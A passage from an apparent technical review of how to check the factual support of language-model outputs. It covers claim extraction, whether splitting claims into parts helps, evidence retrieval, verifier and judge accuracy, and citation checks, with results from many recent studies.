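*VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) measured how much extraction errors changed the final scores. VetScore checks answers to veterinary questions against the excerpts they cite. It gives more weight to claims that could do more harm if wrong, such as a drug dose, and produces a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means every claim has support. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model that now has newer versions, extracted the claims.

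The researchers examined 120 text segments, most of them about a sentence long, and found problems in 11 (9%). In five, the extracted claims changed the meaning of the text. One of these segments linked a higher risk of early death to the combination of old age and a brain lesion, but the extractor also produced a claim about each factor alone. Another described the evidence for low-dose ketamine in horses with abdominal pain as limited, and the extractor added a claim that vets use the drug for this purpose. Three segments needed further splitting, two had unresolved references such as "the same cohort", and one produced claims with no useful content. The researchers found no omissions.

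They then corrected the 11 lists by hand and reran the rest of the system. Four scores stayed the same, five fell and two rose. The average size of the change was 0.07 for the 11 segments and 0.006 across all 120. This extractor's errors therefore had almost no effect on the average score, but they could still matter for a single segment, since the largest correction lowered a score from 1.00 to 0.73.

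The result applies only to one extractor in one field, and to segments short enough for a person to compare with their claims. Finding no omissions in 120 segments is also consistent with a true omission rate of up to about 2.5%. An extractor that misses as much as VeriScore did on the Copilot answers could distort a score far more. Kartáč and colleagues cite earlier work on medical answers in which VeriScore often omitted claims and FActScore produced many redundant, incomplete or invented ones.

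Other evaluators can copy the procedure with little effort by correcting the claim lists for a random sample of outputs, running the verifier on the original and corrected lists, and publishing the difference next to the unsupported-claim rate. For records, the sample should include every field that has more than one reasonable reading.

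## Does splitting claims into smaller parts make checking more accurate?

Extraction methods usually split compound statements, because a verifier may accept a whole claim when most but not all of it is supported. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) gives an example from a summary of a television interview. According to the summary, some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". In the interview, the guest disputed the excuse about labour but accepted the one about weather. If an extractor splits the sentence into four parts, one part is the claim that experts disagree with the airlines about weather, and its lack of support is easier to notice on its own.

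But every extra part needs another verdict, which may be wrong. Splitting can also remove the link between two facts, such as the claim that one caused the other.

### How errors add up

Suppose an extractor splits a claim into five parts, and the verifier's verdict on each part is right 95% of the time, independently of the others. The claim passes only if every part passes, as the definition of full support requires. If all five parts have support, the probability that the claim passes is:

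0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

The verifier therefore rejects almost a quarter of fully supported claims. If one part is unsupported, the claim passes only if the verifier wrongly accepts that part and rightly accepts the other four:

0.05 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.04

About 96% of such claims are still rejected. The same calculation for other numbers of parts gives:

| Parts | Fully supported claims accepted | Claims with one unsupported part rejected |
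|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 90% | 95% |
| 5 | 77% | 96% |
| 10 | 60% | 97% |

If the verifier could judge whole claims as accurately as their parts, at 95%, splitting each claim into five parts would make checking less accurate. Suppose 20 out of 100 claims have one unsupported part and the rest are fully supported. The verifier would report about 23 unsupported claims without splitting and about 37 with it.

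Splitting helps only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. To accept 95% of fully supported five-part claims, the verifier would need to be right about 99% of the time on each part. On the other hand, if it overlooks the unsupported part in half of all whole claims, splitting raises the rejection rate for those claims from 50% to 96%, which could easily justify the extra false alarms. (FActScore never recombines the parts, so its errors do not multiply in this way.)

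The assumption of independence is doubtful, because the parts come from one sentence and the same verifier often judges them against the same passages. If the search misses the right page, the verifier will probably reject all five parts. It would accept 95% of fully supported claims if its five verdicts were always right or wrong together, and 75% if it never made more than one error per claim. The 77% figure is therefore close to the worst case. Correlation matters much less for claims with an unsupported part. They can pass only if the verifier accepts that part, so it rejects at least 95% of them whether or not its errors are correlated.

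### What happened when researchers tried it

Tang and colleagues tested splitting on nine sets of claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Most claims had two to four parts, and a claim was accepted only if every part passed. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims rejected. Splitting raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy from 75.3% to 75.6%, but it also raised the cost of running the benchmark from $107 to $212. For seven smaller verifiers, the change ranged from a gain of 1.2 points to a loss of 3.3. MiniCheck-FT5, the best of the seven, lost 1.4 points, perhaps because it had been trained to check several facts in one sentence.

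These models are now old, but the GPT-4 result is informative about whether errors on different parts of a claim are independent. If GPT-4 had judged each of three parts with roughly 75% accuracy and independent errors, its balanced accuracy would have fallen to about 64%. It did not fall, so either the parts were easier to judge than the whole claim or the errors overlapped.

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tested whether the effect of splitting a claim depends on the evidence given for each part. They collected 399 compound rumours that spread on Twitter during five news events, and split them into 1,169 parts. Annotators gave each part a verdict and marked the sentences in news articles that justified it. Qwen3-14B then judged whether each resolved rumour was true or false. The table gives the model's macro-F1,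 the average of the F1 scores for "true" and "false".

| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole claim with all its evidence | 56.4 |
| Parts with all the evidence repeated for each, no verdicts | 58.1 |
| Parts with all the evidence repeated for each, plus human verdicts | 58.7 |
| Parts with matched evidence, no verdicts | 54.9 |
| Parts with matched evidence, plus human verdicts | 62.7 |

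Akhter and colleagues conclude that splitting a claim into parts helps when each part has its own matched evidence. But their best result also depended on giving the model a human verdict on every part, so people had already done most of the checking. Without those verdicts, splitting with matched evidence scored slightly lower than not splitting.

When Qwen3-14B supplied the verdicts on the parts, the score was 59.6 with matched evidence and 43.4 with all the evidence repeated. Scores varied too much between runs for 59.6 to count as a clear gain, but the fall to 43.4 is large. Two other datasets had neither matched evidence nor verdicts on the parts. Splitting lowered the score from 75.5 to 68.8 on one and made no clear difference on the other.

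The results most favourable to splitting come from *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026). Their system splits a claim, uses rules to check that every name and number has been kept, and repairs any part that fails. They compared it with a FActScore-style prompt and with no splitting, using the same fine-tuned Qwen3-8B verifier throughout.

| Dataset | No splitting | CREDENCE | FActScore-style |
|---|---|---|---|
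| FEVER (Wikipedia) | 89.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| PubHealth (health news) | 68.8% | 69.9% | 68.6% |
| LIAR-PLUS (politics) | 51.1% | 67.0% | 58.3% |
| SciFact (science) | 54.1% | 79.9% | 75.4% |
| CovidFact (COVID-19) | 69.1% | 71.2% | 49.4% |

The large gain on SciFact is weaker evidence for splitting than it appears. Evidence refutes 124 of the 188 claims in the test, so rejecting every claim would score 66%, well above the 54.1% for no splitting. Rejecting a claim if any part fails leads to more rejections, which raises accuracy on such a set even if the verifier interprets the claims no better. Only 12% of the claims use a conjunction to join distinct assertions, so separating those assertions is unlikely to explain a gain of 26 points.

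The paper also describes two incompatible rules for combining verdicts. One takes the majority verdict of the parts, and the other rejects a claim if any part is refuted. The choice matters for the paper's main example, two claims about a gene variant in nerve cells. They differ only in whether the variant delays or causes the loss of certain cells. The verifier accepted both claims whole, but rejected the "causes" part after splitting. Under majority voting, the claim containing that part would still pass because its other two parts had support.

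The comparison between the two splitting methods is more convincing because both used the same verifier. CREDENCE scored higher on all five datasets, by 1 to 22 points. Tran and colleagues attribute the gap to details lost by the FActScore-style prompt. It dropped the number from "1,000 years" in one case, and in another it turned a report of what people said they thought into a statement of what they believed.

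Splitting did some harm in a test on claims that contain numbers. In *Think Right, Not More*, Chungkham, V and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B reason about each claim ten times and label it true, false or conflicting. They chose the final label either by majority vote or with a second model trained to pick the best line of reasoning. Splitting claims into yes/no questions made no real difference to macro-F1 with majority voting (46.2 against 46.4), but lowered it from 53.2 to 51.8 with the second model.

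Most of the loss was on "conflicting" claims, where F1 fell from 40.3 to 35.2. This is surprising because the argument for splitting is strongest for mixed claims. Chungkham and colleagues suggest that some questions concerned side issues and distracted the model. They also argue that ten attempts already cover the different aspects of a claim, which would make splitting redundant. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them separately.

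### Fitting the parts to the verifier

Splitting has no natural endpoint, as Metropolitansky and Larson point out, so a method needs some rule for when to stop. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, propose learning that rule from the verifier. They measure the size of a claim by its atomicity:

atomicity = log₂(number of facts)

A claim with one fact has an atomicity of 0, one with two facts has 1, and one with four has 2. Splitting below 0 produces trivial parts, such as "String exists" from a claim about a poetry collection called *The String*.

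The verifiers they tested were most confident at different sizes. With retrieved passages as evidence, Llama 3 8B did best with single facts, while a T5 model trained for fact-checking did best with four facts at once. Their method, dynamic decomposition, therefore trains a small program to decide when to split:

1. The program looks at a claim and decides whether to split it in two or leave it.
2. If it splits the claim, the verifier judges the new parts.
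3. The program receives a reward equal to the verifier's average confidence in the parts minus its confidence in the claim before the split. Confidence is the gap between the probabilities of "true" and "false".
4. The process repeats until the program decides to leave every remaining part as it is.

The reward uses confidence because nobody has labelled the newly created parts as true or false. Confidence and accuracy were closely correlated across the data, but training a program to raise confidence does not guarantee better accuracy. On compound claims written by Perplexity, both rose, accuracy by an average of 12 points. On ChatGPT's claims with four facts each, confidence rose slightly, but only 65.2% of the verdicts made with retrieved evidence were right. With four fixed methods of splitting, 80.9% to 88.7% were right.

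Magomere and colleagues later retested dynamic decomposition and found that it split each input into only 1.66 parts on average. With this method, the verifier accepted 93.7% of the supported answers in a set of long Microsoft Copilot answers but caught only 8.0% of the unsupported ones. They suggest that a search based on a long, mostly true passage is unlikely to find evidence against its one false statement.

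Very fine splitting did poorly too. The FActScore prompt averaged 22.9 parts and scored a macro-F1 of 65.5 across six tests. Magomere and colleagues' method, which also uses feedback from the verifier but adds a reward for well-formed parts, scored 71.8 with 8.1 parts. Part size may not explain the whole difference, because the methods also differ in how well they word the parts. The test of dynamic decomposition also used a different verifier from the others.

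### Why do the results differ?

The benefit of splitting probably depends on whether the verifier already has the right evidence. In the *MiniCheck* test, the verifier received the relevant document with each claim, so splitting could help only with judging the claim. Tang and colleagues note that splitting may still be necessary for finding evidence. This fits the failure on Copilot's long answers, where the system had to search the web. An evaluator could search for each part separately and then give the verifier the whole claim with everything the search found, although none of these experiments tested that combination.

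The quality of the parts also matters, as the gap between CREDENCE and the FActScore-style prompt shows. The mix of true and false claims in the test matters too, because requiring every part to pass will tend to look good where most claims are false and bad where most are true. Most claims in ordinary model output may well be supported, and if so, false alarms would be the larger danger.

No experiment has varied all these conditions together, so this explanation is tentative. Evaluators can test this on their own material by labelling a sample of claims and running the verifier on each claim both whole and split. They should measure the share of supported claims accepted separately from the share of unsupported claims rejected, because splitting can raise one and lower the other with little change in overall accuracy. Even if accuracy stays the same, splitting may be worth doing because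 it shows which part of a claim failed.

### Order, cause and implication

Suppose a source reports that a patient fainted and later began taking a drug, but a model writes that the patient began taking the drug and then fainted. If an extractor splits the model's sentence into "the patient began taking the drug" and "the patient fainted", the source supports both parts. The error is in the order of events, which neither part states.

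*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark built from this kind of error. For each of 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, GPT-4o mini listed the events, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote a new story that presented the shuffled order as the real one. In the paper's example, Mike's violence leads Amy to end their relationship, and she later goes out with John. The altered version uses the same events but puts the outing first, so that it seems to provoke the violence.

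Each false story had four versions, from easy to extremely hard. The easy versions reversed the order of 80% to 90% of all pairs of events, and the hardest reversed 5% to 15%. Two annotators checked a sample of 200 false stories and found that nearly all kept the original events but changed the meaning.

The results below use AUC, the probability that an evaluation method scores a randomly chosen true summary higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counted as half. AUC is given as a percentage, so 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

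| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 50.9 | 51.1 | 50.2 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o mini judging the whole text | 68.8 | 66.4 | 63.2 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
| DoveScore | 69.1 | 68.3 | 65.8 | 57.9 | 65.3 |

FActScore performed at chance, as one would expect of a method that never compares the parts. DoveScore is Zheng and colleagues' remedy. It separates events from descriptions, which have no place in the order, and checks each one against the source. It then sorts the supported events twice, once by their order in the source and once by their order in the output:

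DoveScore = α × E × O + (1 − α) × D

Here E is the share of events that are supported, D is the share of descriptions that are supported, and α is the share of all facts that are events. O is one minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. In the fainting example, both events are supported, so E is 1, but their only pair is reversed, so O is 0. There are no descriptions, so α is 1 and the DoveScore is 0, whereas FActScore would give the sentence a perfect score.

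DoveScore scored only about one point higher on average than asking the same model to judge the whole text, and slightly lower on the hardest stories. All three methods in the table used GPT-4o mini, which also wrote the false stories, so newer models may do better.

DoveScore also checks the order of events but not cause, so it would give a full score to "pressure fell because patients took the drug" even if the source reported only that the fall came after the drug. CREDENCE's prompt also leaves cause unchecked, because it has the model split "A because B" into A and B.

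Implications are harder to extract because the output does not state them. Suppose a model writes, "Twelve patients left the trial early. The drug can cause fainting." Both sentences might have support, but together they suggest that patients left because they fainted. An extractor that lists only what the text entails would correctly omit this suggestion, and a check of cause or order would find nothing wrong. Someone has to decide what a reader would conclude from the two sentences together and check that conclusion as a separate claim.

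## How is a claim matched to evidence, and how often is the verdict wrong?

After an extractor lists the claims, a search has to find the relevant evidence for each claim before a verifier can judge it. If the search returns S1 and S2 but misses S3, the verdict on "twelve patients left early" is "not addressed", just as it would be if the source did not contain S3.

### Finding the evidence

Search software usually cuts the source into short passages and ranks them by their similarity to the claim. A common formula, BM25, counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight. Other systems convert each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. The verifier then receives only the highest-ranked passages.

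The Wikipedia search described earlier found complete evidence for 54 of 66 claims. Suppose a search does equally well on an output with 100 claims, 80 of them fully supported. Even a perfect verifier would have complete evidence for only about 65 of the 80, so the measured unsupported-claim rate would be about 35% instead of 20%.

A missed passage can also make a claim look better supported than it is. If a later sentence corrects the 6 mmHg figure to 4 mmHg and the search misses that sentence, the verifier will accept the wrong figure.

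An evaluator can save the passages used for each verdict to help distinguish a failed search from a real lack of support. For a sample of claims judged unsupported, a person then looks through the full source and reruns the verifier with any evidence the search missed. If the verdict changes to "fully supported", the original verdict was wrong because the search missed that evidence.

### Four kinds of verifier

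The simplest verifiers measure word overlap:

score = claim words that appear in the evidence ÷ all words in the claim

The table applies this formula to two claims from the trial record and three invented ones, with S1 to S3 as the evidence.

| Claim | Word overlap | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The drug lowers systolic blood pressure by 6 mmHg | 89% | Partly supported |
| The drug is well tolerated | 40% | Not addressed |
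| The drug raised systolic blood pressure by 6 mmHg | 89% | Contradicted |
| Systolic pressure fell by an average of 240 mmHg | 100% | Contradicted |
| One in twenty participants dropped out | 0% | Fully supported |

The absurd claim of a 240 mmHg fall gets a perfect score because all its words appear somewhere in the source. The only fully supported claim scores zero because its words differ from the source's, so no cut-off could separate the supported claims from the others.

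Entailment models learn from pairs of texts that people have labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral, and they return a probability for each label. For the trial record, "neutral" is the right label for both "lowers" and "well tolerated". The label therefore does not show that the source confirms the 6 mmHg figure but contains nothing about tolerability.

Small trained verifiers are built specifically to check claims against documents. In *MiniCheck*, much of the training data comes from a procedure that makes near misses. For a fact such as "one in twenty patients left early", it works like this:

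1. GPT-4 writes two sentences that support the fact only in combination, for instance "The trial enrolled 240 adults" and "Twelve patients left early".
2. GPT-4 writes a document containing both, which becomes a supported example.
3. GPT-4 writes another document without one of the sentences. If a check confirms that the remaining information does not support the fact, this becomes an unsupported example.

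The researchers combined about 14,000 synthetic examples with 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset, in which they relabelled both "neutral" and "contradiction" as unsupported. The resulting verifier returns a single score, normally with a cut-off of 0.5. All four claims in the trial record should score below the cut-off. The score cannot distinguish contradicted claims from those the source does not address, but the unsupported-claim rate counts both.

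A prompted judge receives the claim, the evidence and written definitions of the verdicts. It can use all four verdicts and explain its choice, so it could mark "lowers" as partly supported and identify the causal link as the missing part. Its results depend heavily on the instructions. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B often marked claims that involved any rounding as false, until the researchers changed the prompt to allow rounding. Most of the "false" verdicts from a second judge, Qwen3, also came from minor rounding differences.

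### Are larger judges more accurate?

In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) removed the search step by giving every verifier the same passages. They used 300 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims investigated by fact-checking organisations. For each claim, the verifier received at least eight items, a mix of the annotators' questions and answers about that claim and similar items about other claims. The reference verdict was "supported" for 105 claims, "refuted" for 105, "not enough information" for 45 and "conflicting evidence" for 45.

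In the table, B stands for billions of parameters, a measure of a model's size. A definite verdict is any verdict except "not enough information".

| Verifier | Correct, of 300 | Definite verdicts | Definite verdicts that were correct | Supported claims recognised, of 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 186 | 203 | 75% | 72 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 156 | 146 | 81% | 44 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 157 | 159 | 76% | 44 |
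| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 99 | 79 | 72% | 19 |
| Five votes by Qwen 3.5 9B | 196 | 212 | 77% | 74 |

The 27B judge's definite verdicts were slightly more reliable than the 9B judge's, but it gave far fewer of them. An evaluator who counted every verdict except "supported" as unsupported would wrongly flag 33 of the 105 supported claims with the 9B judge and 61 with the 27B judge.

Some of those 61 may not be real errors. One claim named two men who threw bacon at a mosque and were sentenced to eight months in prison. The evidence described the crime and the sentences but did not name the men. The 9B judge accepted the claim, as the annotators had, but the 27B judge did not, because the names were missing. If full support requires evidence for every part of a claim, the 27B judge was right.

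The setup may also have favoured the smaller model, because Pavlíček and colleagues had developed the prompt with it. They turned off reasoning for all models and ran them in compressed form. The experiment does not show that larger models are generally worse verifiers, but evaluators shouldn't choose a verifier on size alone.

The 9B judge assessed each claim five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and the majority verdict counted. This added 10 correct verdicts but took about five times as much compute. The five verdicts agreed on only 200 of the 300 claims, so passage order alone can change a verdict.

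The study also tested a "Tribunal", in which two model roles propose quotations for or against a claim, software checks that the quotations exist, and a third role judges what each one shows. With the 9B model in every role, the Tribunal was right on only 164 claims, mainly because it reached no verdict on 132. Using the single judge's verdicts for those 132 claims brought the total to 195 correct, about the same as voting and with a similar amount of computation.

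### Does the verifier use the evidence?

A verifier can give the right verdict without using the evidence, because it may have learned the facts in training. To test for this, an evaluator can withhold the evidence and run the verifier again. The correct verdict is then "not enough information", so the test needs no new labels. A verifier that used the evidence should switch to this verdict, while one that relied on its training will probably repeat its earlier verdict.

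Pavlíček and colleagues ran this test by replacing the annotated evidence with items about other claims. The 9B judge still gave a definite verdict on 43 of the 300 claims (14%), the 27B judge on 21 (7%), and two versions of the Tribunal on 38 and 25. Between 63% and 81% of these verdicts matched the reference label.

Memory could explain those matches, but so could the replacement items, which were on related topics and may sometimes have contained relevant facts, so the rates are not pure error rates. At least one verdict was a plain misreading, though. The claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, and an item about an unrelated story mentioned "a prank website called React 365". The Tribunal using only the 9B model took this as evidence against the claim and judged the claim refuted.

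An evaluator needs to test a verifier both with the evidence present and with it missing, because a verifier that always answered "not enough information" would score perfectly when the evidence was missing and still be useless. The 27B judge did better than the 9B judge when the evidence was missing, but it also rejected more supported claims when the evidence was present.

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, remove evidence repeatedly. The verifier gives a verdict and lists the sentences it relied on. Software deletes those sentences and asks again, for four rounds. The main measure compares accuracy before the first deletion (a₀) with accuracy after it (a₁):

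immediate sensitivity = 1 − a₁ ÷ a₀

A score of 1 means no correct verdict survives the first deletion. The table converts the published scores back into accuracy on FEVER, a set of claims about Wikipedia articles. All the claims tested were originally supported or refuted, so high accuracy after deletion is a bad sign.

| Verifier | All evidence | After one deletion | After four deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
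| GPT-4o mini | 87% | 39% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 20% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 47% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96% | 86% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with REAL | 96% | 1% | 0% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made Llama much more accurate, but it also made the model respond almost the same way when the evidence was removed. Deng and colleagues propose a remedy called REAL, which trains the model on each claim twice, once with the evidence and the correct verdict, and once without the evidence and with "not enough information" as the answer.

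The study's design partly explains the contrast between the two training methods. The study excluded claims originally labelled "not enough information", so ordinary fine-tuning apparently gave the model no examples of that verdict. A verdict may also be right to stay the same after one deletion, because a second sentence in the source can support the same claim. Repeated deletion reduces this problem.

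On one of the other datasets, which contains claims about climate change, REAL was less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning when all the evidence was present (74.9% compared with 84.5%).

### Small verifiers on peer reviews

In *PremiseCheck*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether verifiers could find factual errors in peer reviews of scientific papers. For example, one reviewer complained that a method was "only tested on the Gopher model", although the paper also reported results for another model. The benchmark contains 9,267 review comments on 217 papers. The table gives AUC (50 is chance) for reviews of language-processing papers.

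| Verifier | AUC on whole comments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 63.2 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 59.5 |
| MiniCheck-T5 | 56.6 |
| Jev | 49.9 |
| GPT-5.5 without reasoning | 49.3 |

Jev is a cheap commercial model that returns the probability that a statement holds in a text. It did no better than chance here, and even GPT-5.5 with reasoning did poorly. A review comment often combines several assertions and leaves some implicit. On single statements that people wrote out from reviews of machine-learning papers, Jev scored 83.8 and GPT-5.5 81.2.

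Song and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.5 rewrite each comment as a short list of explicit statements, without seeing the paper. Jev then scored each statement against the paper, and the comment received the lowest of these scores. This raised Jev's AUC from 49.9 to 63.0, level with GPT-5.5.

The same step lowered MiniCheck-7B's AUC from 59.5 to 54.0, because the model rejected too many correct statements. Of the correct statements, excluding those that said something was missing from the paper, it gave 25.5% a probability below 0.3, compared with 11.2% for Jev. Comments contained 3.3 statements on average, and wrongly rejecting one statement was enough to reject a correct comment.

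The wording of the question affected the score too: Jev's AUC was 67.6 when asked whether the paper contradicted each statement and 63.0 when asked whether the paper supported it. The question about support also penalises statements that the paper does not address. That is a drawback when looking for misstatements, but a count of unsupported claims requires it. An evaluator who switched to asking about contradiction would let unsupported claims such as "well tolerated" pass.

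Some of the low scores may reflect questionable expert labels. Three annotators examined 50 errors that the method had missed in the language-processing reviews and traced 40% of them to such labels.

### Does reasoning help small verifiers?

Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026), in *ThinknCheck*, trained one version of the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to write a short line of reasoning before its verdict and another to give only the verdict. The table compares both with MiniCheck-7B on the *MiniCheck* benchmark, scientific claims, and claims that require school arithmetic. The first two columns give balanced accuracy and the last gives ordinary accuracy. Always giving the same answer would score 50 in each column.

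| Verifier | *MiniCheck* benchmark | Scientific claims | Arithmetic claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck-7B | 77.4 | 50.0 | 51.3 |
| ThinknCheck without reasoning | 57.5 | 21.7 | 49.4 |
| ThinknCheck | 78.1 | 64.7 | 52.2 |
| ThinknCheck with extra science and arithmetic training | 79.2 | 66.4 | 61.0 |

With one seventh as many parameters, ThinknCheck matched MiniCheck-7B on the main benchmark and beat it on science. However, ThinknCheck was trained on the development portion of the main benchmark, which may give it an advantage over verifiers trained on other data.

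The gain from reasoning may also be smaller than it appears in the table. A score of 21.7 is far below the score from giving the same answer every time, so the version without reasoning may have had a technical fault, such as answers that the scoring program couldn't read. Asking the original Gemma model to reason step by step, without additional training, lowered its score on the main benchmark from 55.7 to 51.4.

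The verifier tended to accept claims that merely shared words with the source when its reasoning was very short, and to reject supported claims when its reasoning was very long. Harder claims probably lead to longer reasoning, so limiting the length might not prevent those rejections.

### How often do judges agree with people?

Results are much better on some matching tasks. For *DocScope*, a benchmark of questions about long PDF documents, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared several judges with the majority verdict of human annotators. The table shows the range across judges. Alpha is Krippendorff's alpha, as before, and Cohen's kappa measures agreement between a judge and the human majority on the same scale, where 1 is perfect agreement.

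| Question for the judge | Accuracy | Kappa, judge and people | Alpha among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the answer match the reference answer? | 96–97% | 0.92–0.95 | 0.89 |
| Does the output correctly state a reference fact? | 91–95% | 0.77–0.88 | 0.61 |
| Does the marked part of the page contain the evidence? | 77–90% | 0.63–0.82 | 0.53 |

Qwen3.6-Plus was the most accurate judge on the first two questions. Its kappa on reference facts fell from 0.88 to 0.83 when it judged several facts in one call, perhaps because the facts interfered with each other.

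These figures overstate how well a judge can check a claim against a whole document. In the first two tasks, people had already found the evidence and written down the right answer or fact, so the judge only had to compare short texts.

### Why do the results vary so much?

An AUC of 63 and an accuracy of 95% cannot be compared directly because they are different measures. The tasks also differ in difficulty, and the clearest cause is how explicitly the claim is stated. Rewriting review comments as separate statements raised Jev's performance from chance to the level of GPT-5.5, with the same papers and verifier.

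The error rate probably also depends on how much searching and calculation the verifier has to do. Checking a reviewer's complaint that something is missing may require searching the entire paper, whereas the *DocScope* judges compared an answer with a short reference. Small verifiers performed close to chance on the arithmetic claims, even though the relevant numbers were in the text.

Human disagreement also limits measured accuracy, because a judge cannot match labels that people would not reproduce. Across the three tasks in *DocScope*, judges did best where annotators agreed most and worst where they agreed least. Three tasks are too few to establish a general rule, but ambiguous benchmark labels also limit measured accuracy.

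A fact-checking model's accuracy can vary even within one answer. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 1,913 claims from answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. All six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones. An average over all claims would hide this lower accuracy on the claims that matter most to the reader.

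### A catalogue of matching errors

Each matching error affects the unsupported-claim rate in a different way. Wrongly accepting a claim lowers the rate, and wrongly rejecting one raises it.

| Error | Example | Effect on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Right topic, wrong claim | The verifier accepts "well tolerated" because S3 is about patients leaving the trial | Lowers it |
| Right number, wrong entity | The verifier accepts "twelve patients had side effects" because S3 contains "twelve" | Lowers it |
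| Several passages needed together | The verifier rejects "one in twenty patients left early" because neither S1 nor S3 is enough alone | Raises it |
| Calculation needed | A company's tables imply revenue growth of 12.3% but do not state it | Either |
| Truncated source | The verifier receives ten pages, and the evidence is on page twelve | Usually raises it |
| Outdated source | An old trial register lists 240 participants, and the current one lists 260 | Either |
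| Verdict from memory | The verifier accepts "well tolerated" because it remembers another trial of the drug | Usually lowers it |

The design of some verifiers makes it hard to combine passages. *MiniCheck* compares a claim with one document at a time and accepts the claim if any single document supports it. If S1 and S3 were in separate documents, the claim about one in twenty patients would fail. The researchers' own test data did not require combining documents, but an evaluator can join them before the check.

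Ordinary code is more dependable than a small verifier for claims that need a calculation. The revenue example comes from *VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a system in which a model calculates figures in code and links each claim to the variable that holds the result, so a reader can rerun the calculation. The claim can still misdescribe the result, for example by presenting quarterly growth as annual growth.

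Truncation may also lead a verifier to accept a false claim that something is absent, such as "the source reports no deaths", because the deaths are in the part it never received. In *PremiseCheck*, Jev received at most the first 24,000 tokens of each paper. Annotators traced none of 164 sampled failures to this limit, probably because most papers were much shorter. In 18 cases, however, the evidence was outside the paper's text, so a higher limit would not have helped.

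An outdated source can make a current claim look wrong or an old one look right. Niwa and colleagues address this by setting a date for each verdict and choosing in advance which web sources count as evidence. A verifier's memory can also cause it to wrongly accept or reject a claim. For example, it might reject a claim that the source supports because its memory contains a different figure.

As with missing context, errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so a verifier can give the right rate of unsupported claims despite many wrong verdicts. An evaluator can detect this by labelling a sample by hand and counting separately the supported claims marked unsupported and the unsupported claims marked supported. The evaluator can then use those counts to correct the rate for other outputs of the same kind.

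## Do citations, quotations and evidence identifiers show support?

Pointer checks, such as checking whether the cited S2 exists, need less computation and are more predictable than a verifier because they do not interpret the claim or the evidence. As the trial record showed, a claim can pass such a check without being supported.

The table lists five checks, roughly from weakest to strongest, with examples based on the trial record. Deciding whether a topic fits usually requires a model, so the topic check is not purely mechanical.

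| Check | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The identifier exists | A citation of S9, which is not in the source | A citation of S2 for "well tolerated" |
| The link opens | A deleted or invented web page | A page about a different drug |
| The topic fits | A page about a different drug | A page about the right drug with nothing on side effects |
| The quotation is verbatim | Invented or altered wording | A genuine sentence that covers half the claim |
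| The names and numbers occur in the source | "A fall of 9 mmHg" | "240 patients left early" |

A claim that passes one check can still fail the ones above it. For example, a verbatim quotation can be off topic, and a claim with the right numbers can cite a dead link.

### Real papers that do not support the claim

A model wrote that a COVID-19 vaccine remained about 91% effective and cited a paper by its number in PubMed, an index of medical research. That number belongs to a real eye study, but the study never mentions a vaccine. Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, notes that the 91% figure was roughly right, so only the citation was wrong.

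Jeong gave three open-weight models search tools and unsolved biomedical questions, then checked the 4,863 citations they produced. Only about 35 (0.7%) led to no record. An earlier version of this check reported more than ten times as many invented citations because it counted temporary server refusals as missing records. Even the simplest check, whether a cited record exists, can therefore be wrong, so evaluators should retry failed requests before calling a citation invented.

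Two judges then compared each claim with the title and abstract of the cited paper. GLM-5.1, which was also one of the three models tested, found that 15.9% of 4,649 real citations did not support their claim. Claude Opus 4.7 put the figure at 10.6% on a slightly larger set. Both rates leave out citations with partial support, which made up another 46.7% in GLM-5.1's published results. If only full support counts, 62.6% of the citations fell short. (Elsewhere the paper puts partial support at 28.1%, which would make the total 44.0%.)

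An abstract omits most of a paper, so a claim taken from the full results can look unsupported when checked against the abstract alone. Jeong tested for this by having the full text judged for 149 citations, and 16.1% did not support their claim. Using abstracts therefore does not seem to have inflated the rate, although with a sample of this size the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 23%. Non-experts who checked some of the verdicts flagged fewer citations than the judges did, and agreed with the judges only weakly to moderately (kappa of 0.29 and 0.51). No medical experts have checked the verdicts yet.

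Reference answers can have the same fault. A language model wrote one for each question, and almost all the papers it cited exist. But roughly 74% of the 360 or so citations that Jeong had judged did not support the claim. Grading against those answers would have rewarded models for repeating wrong citations.

### Working links and relevant pages

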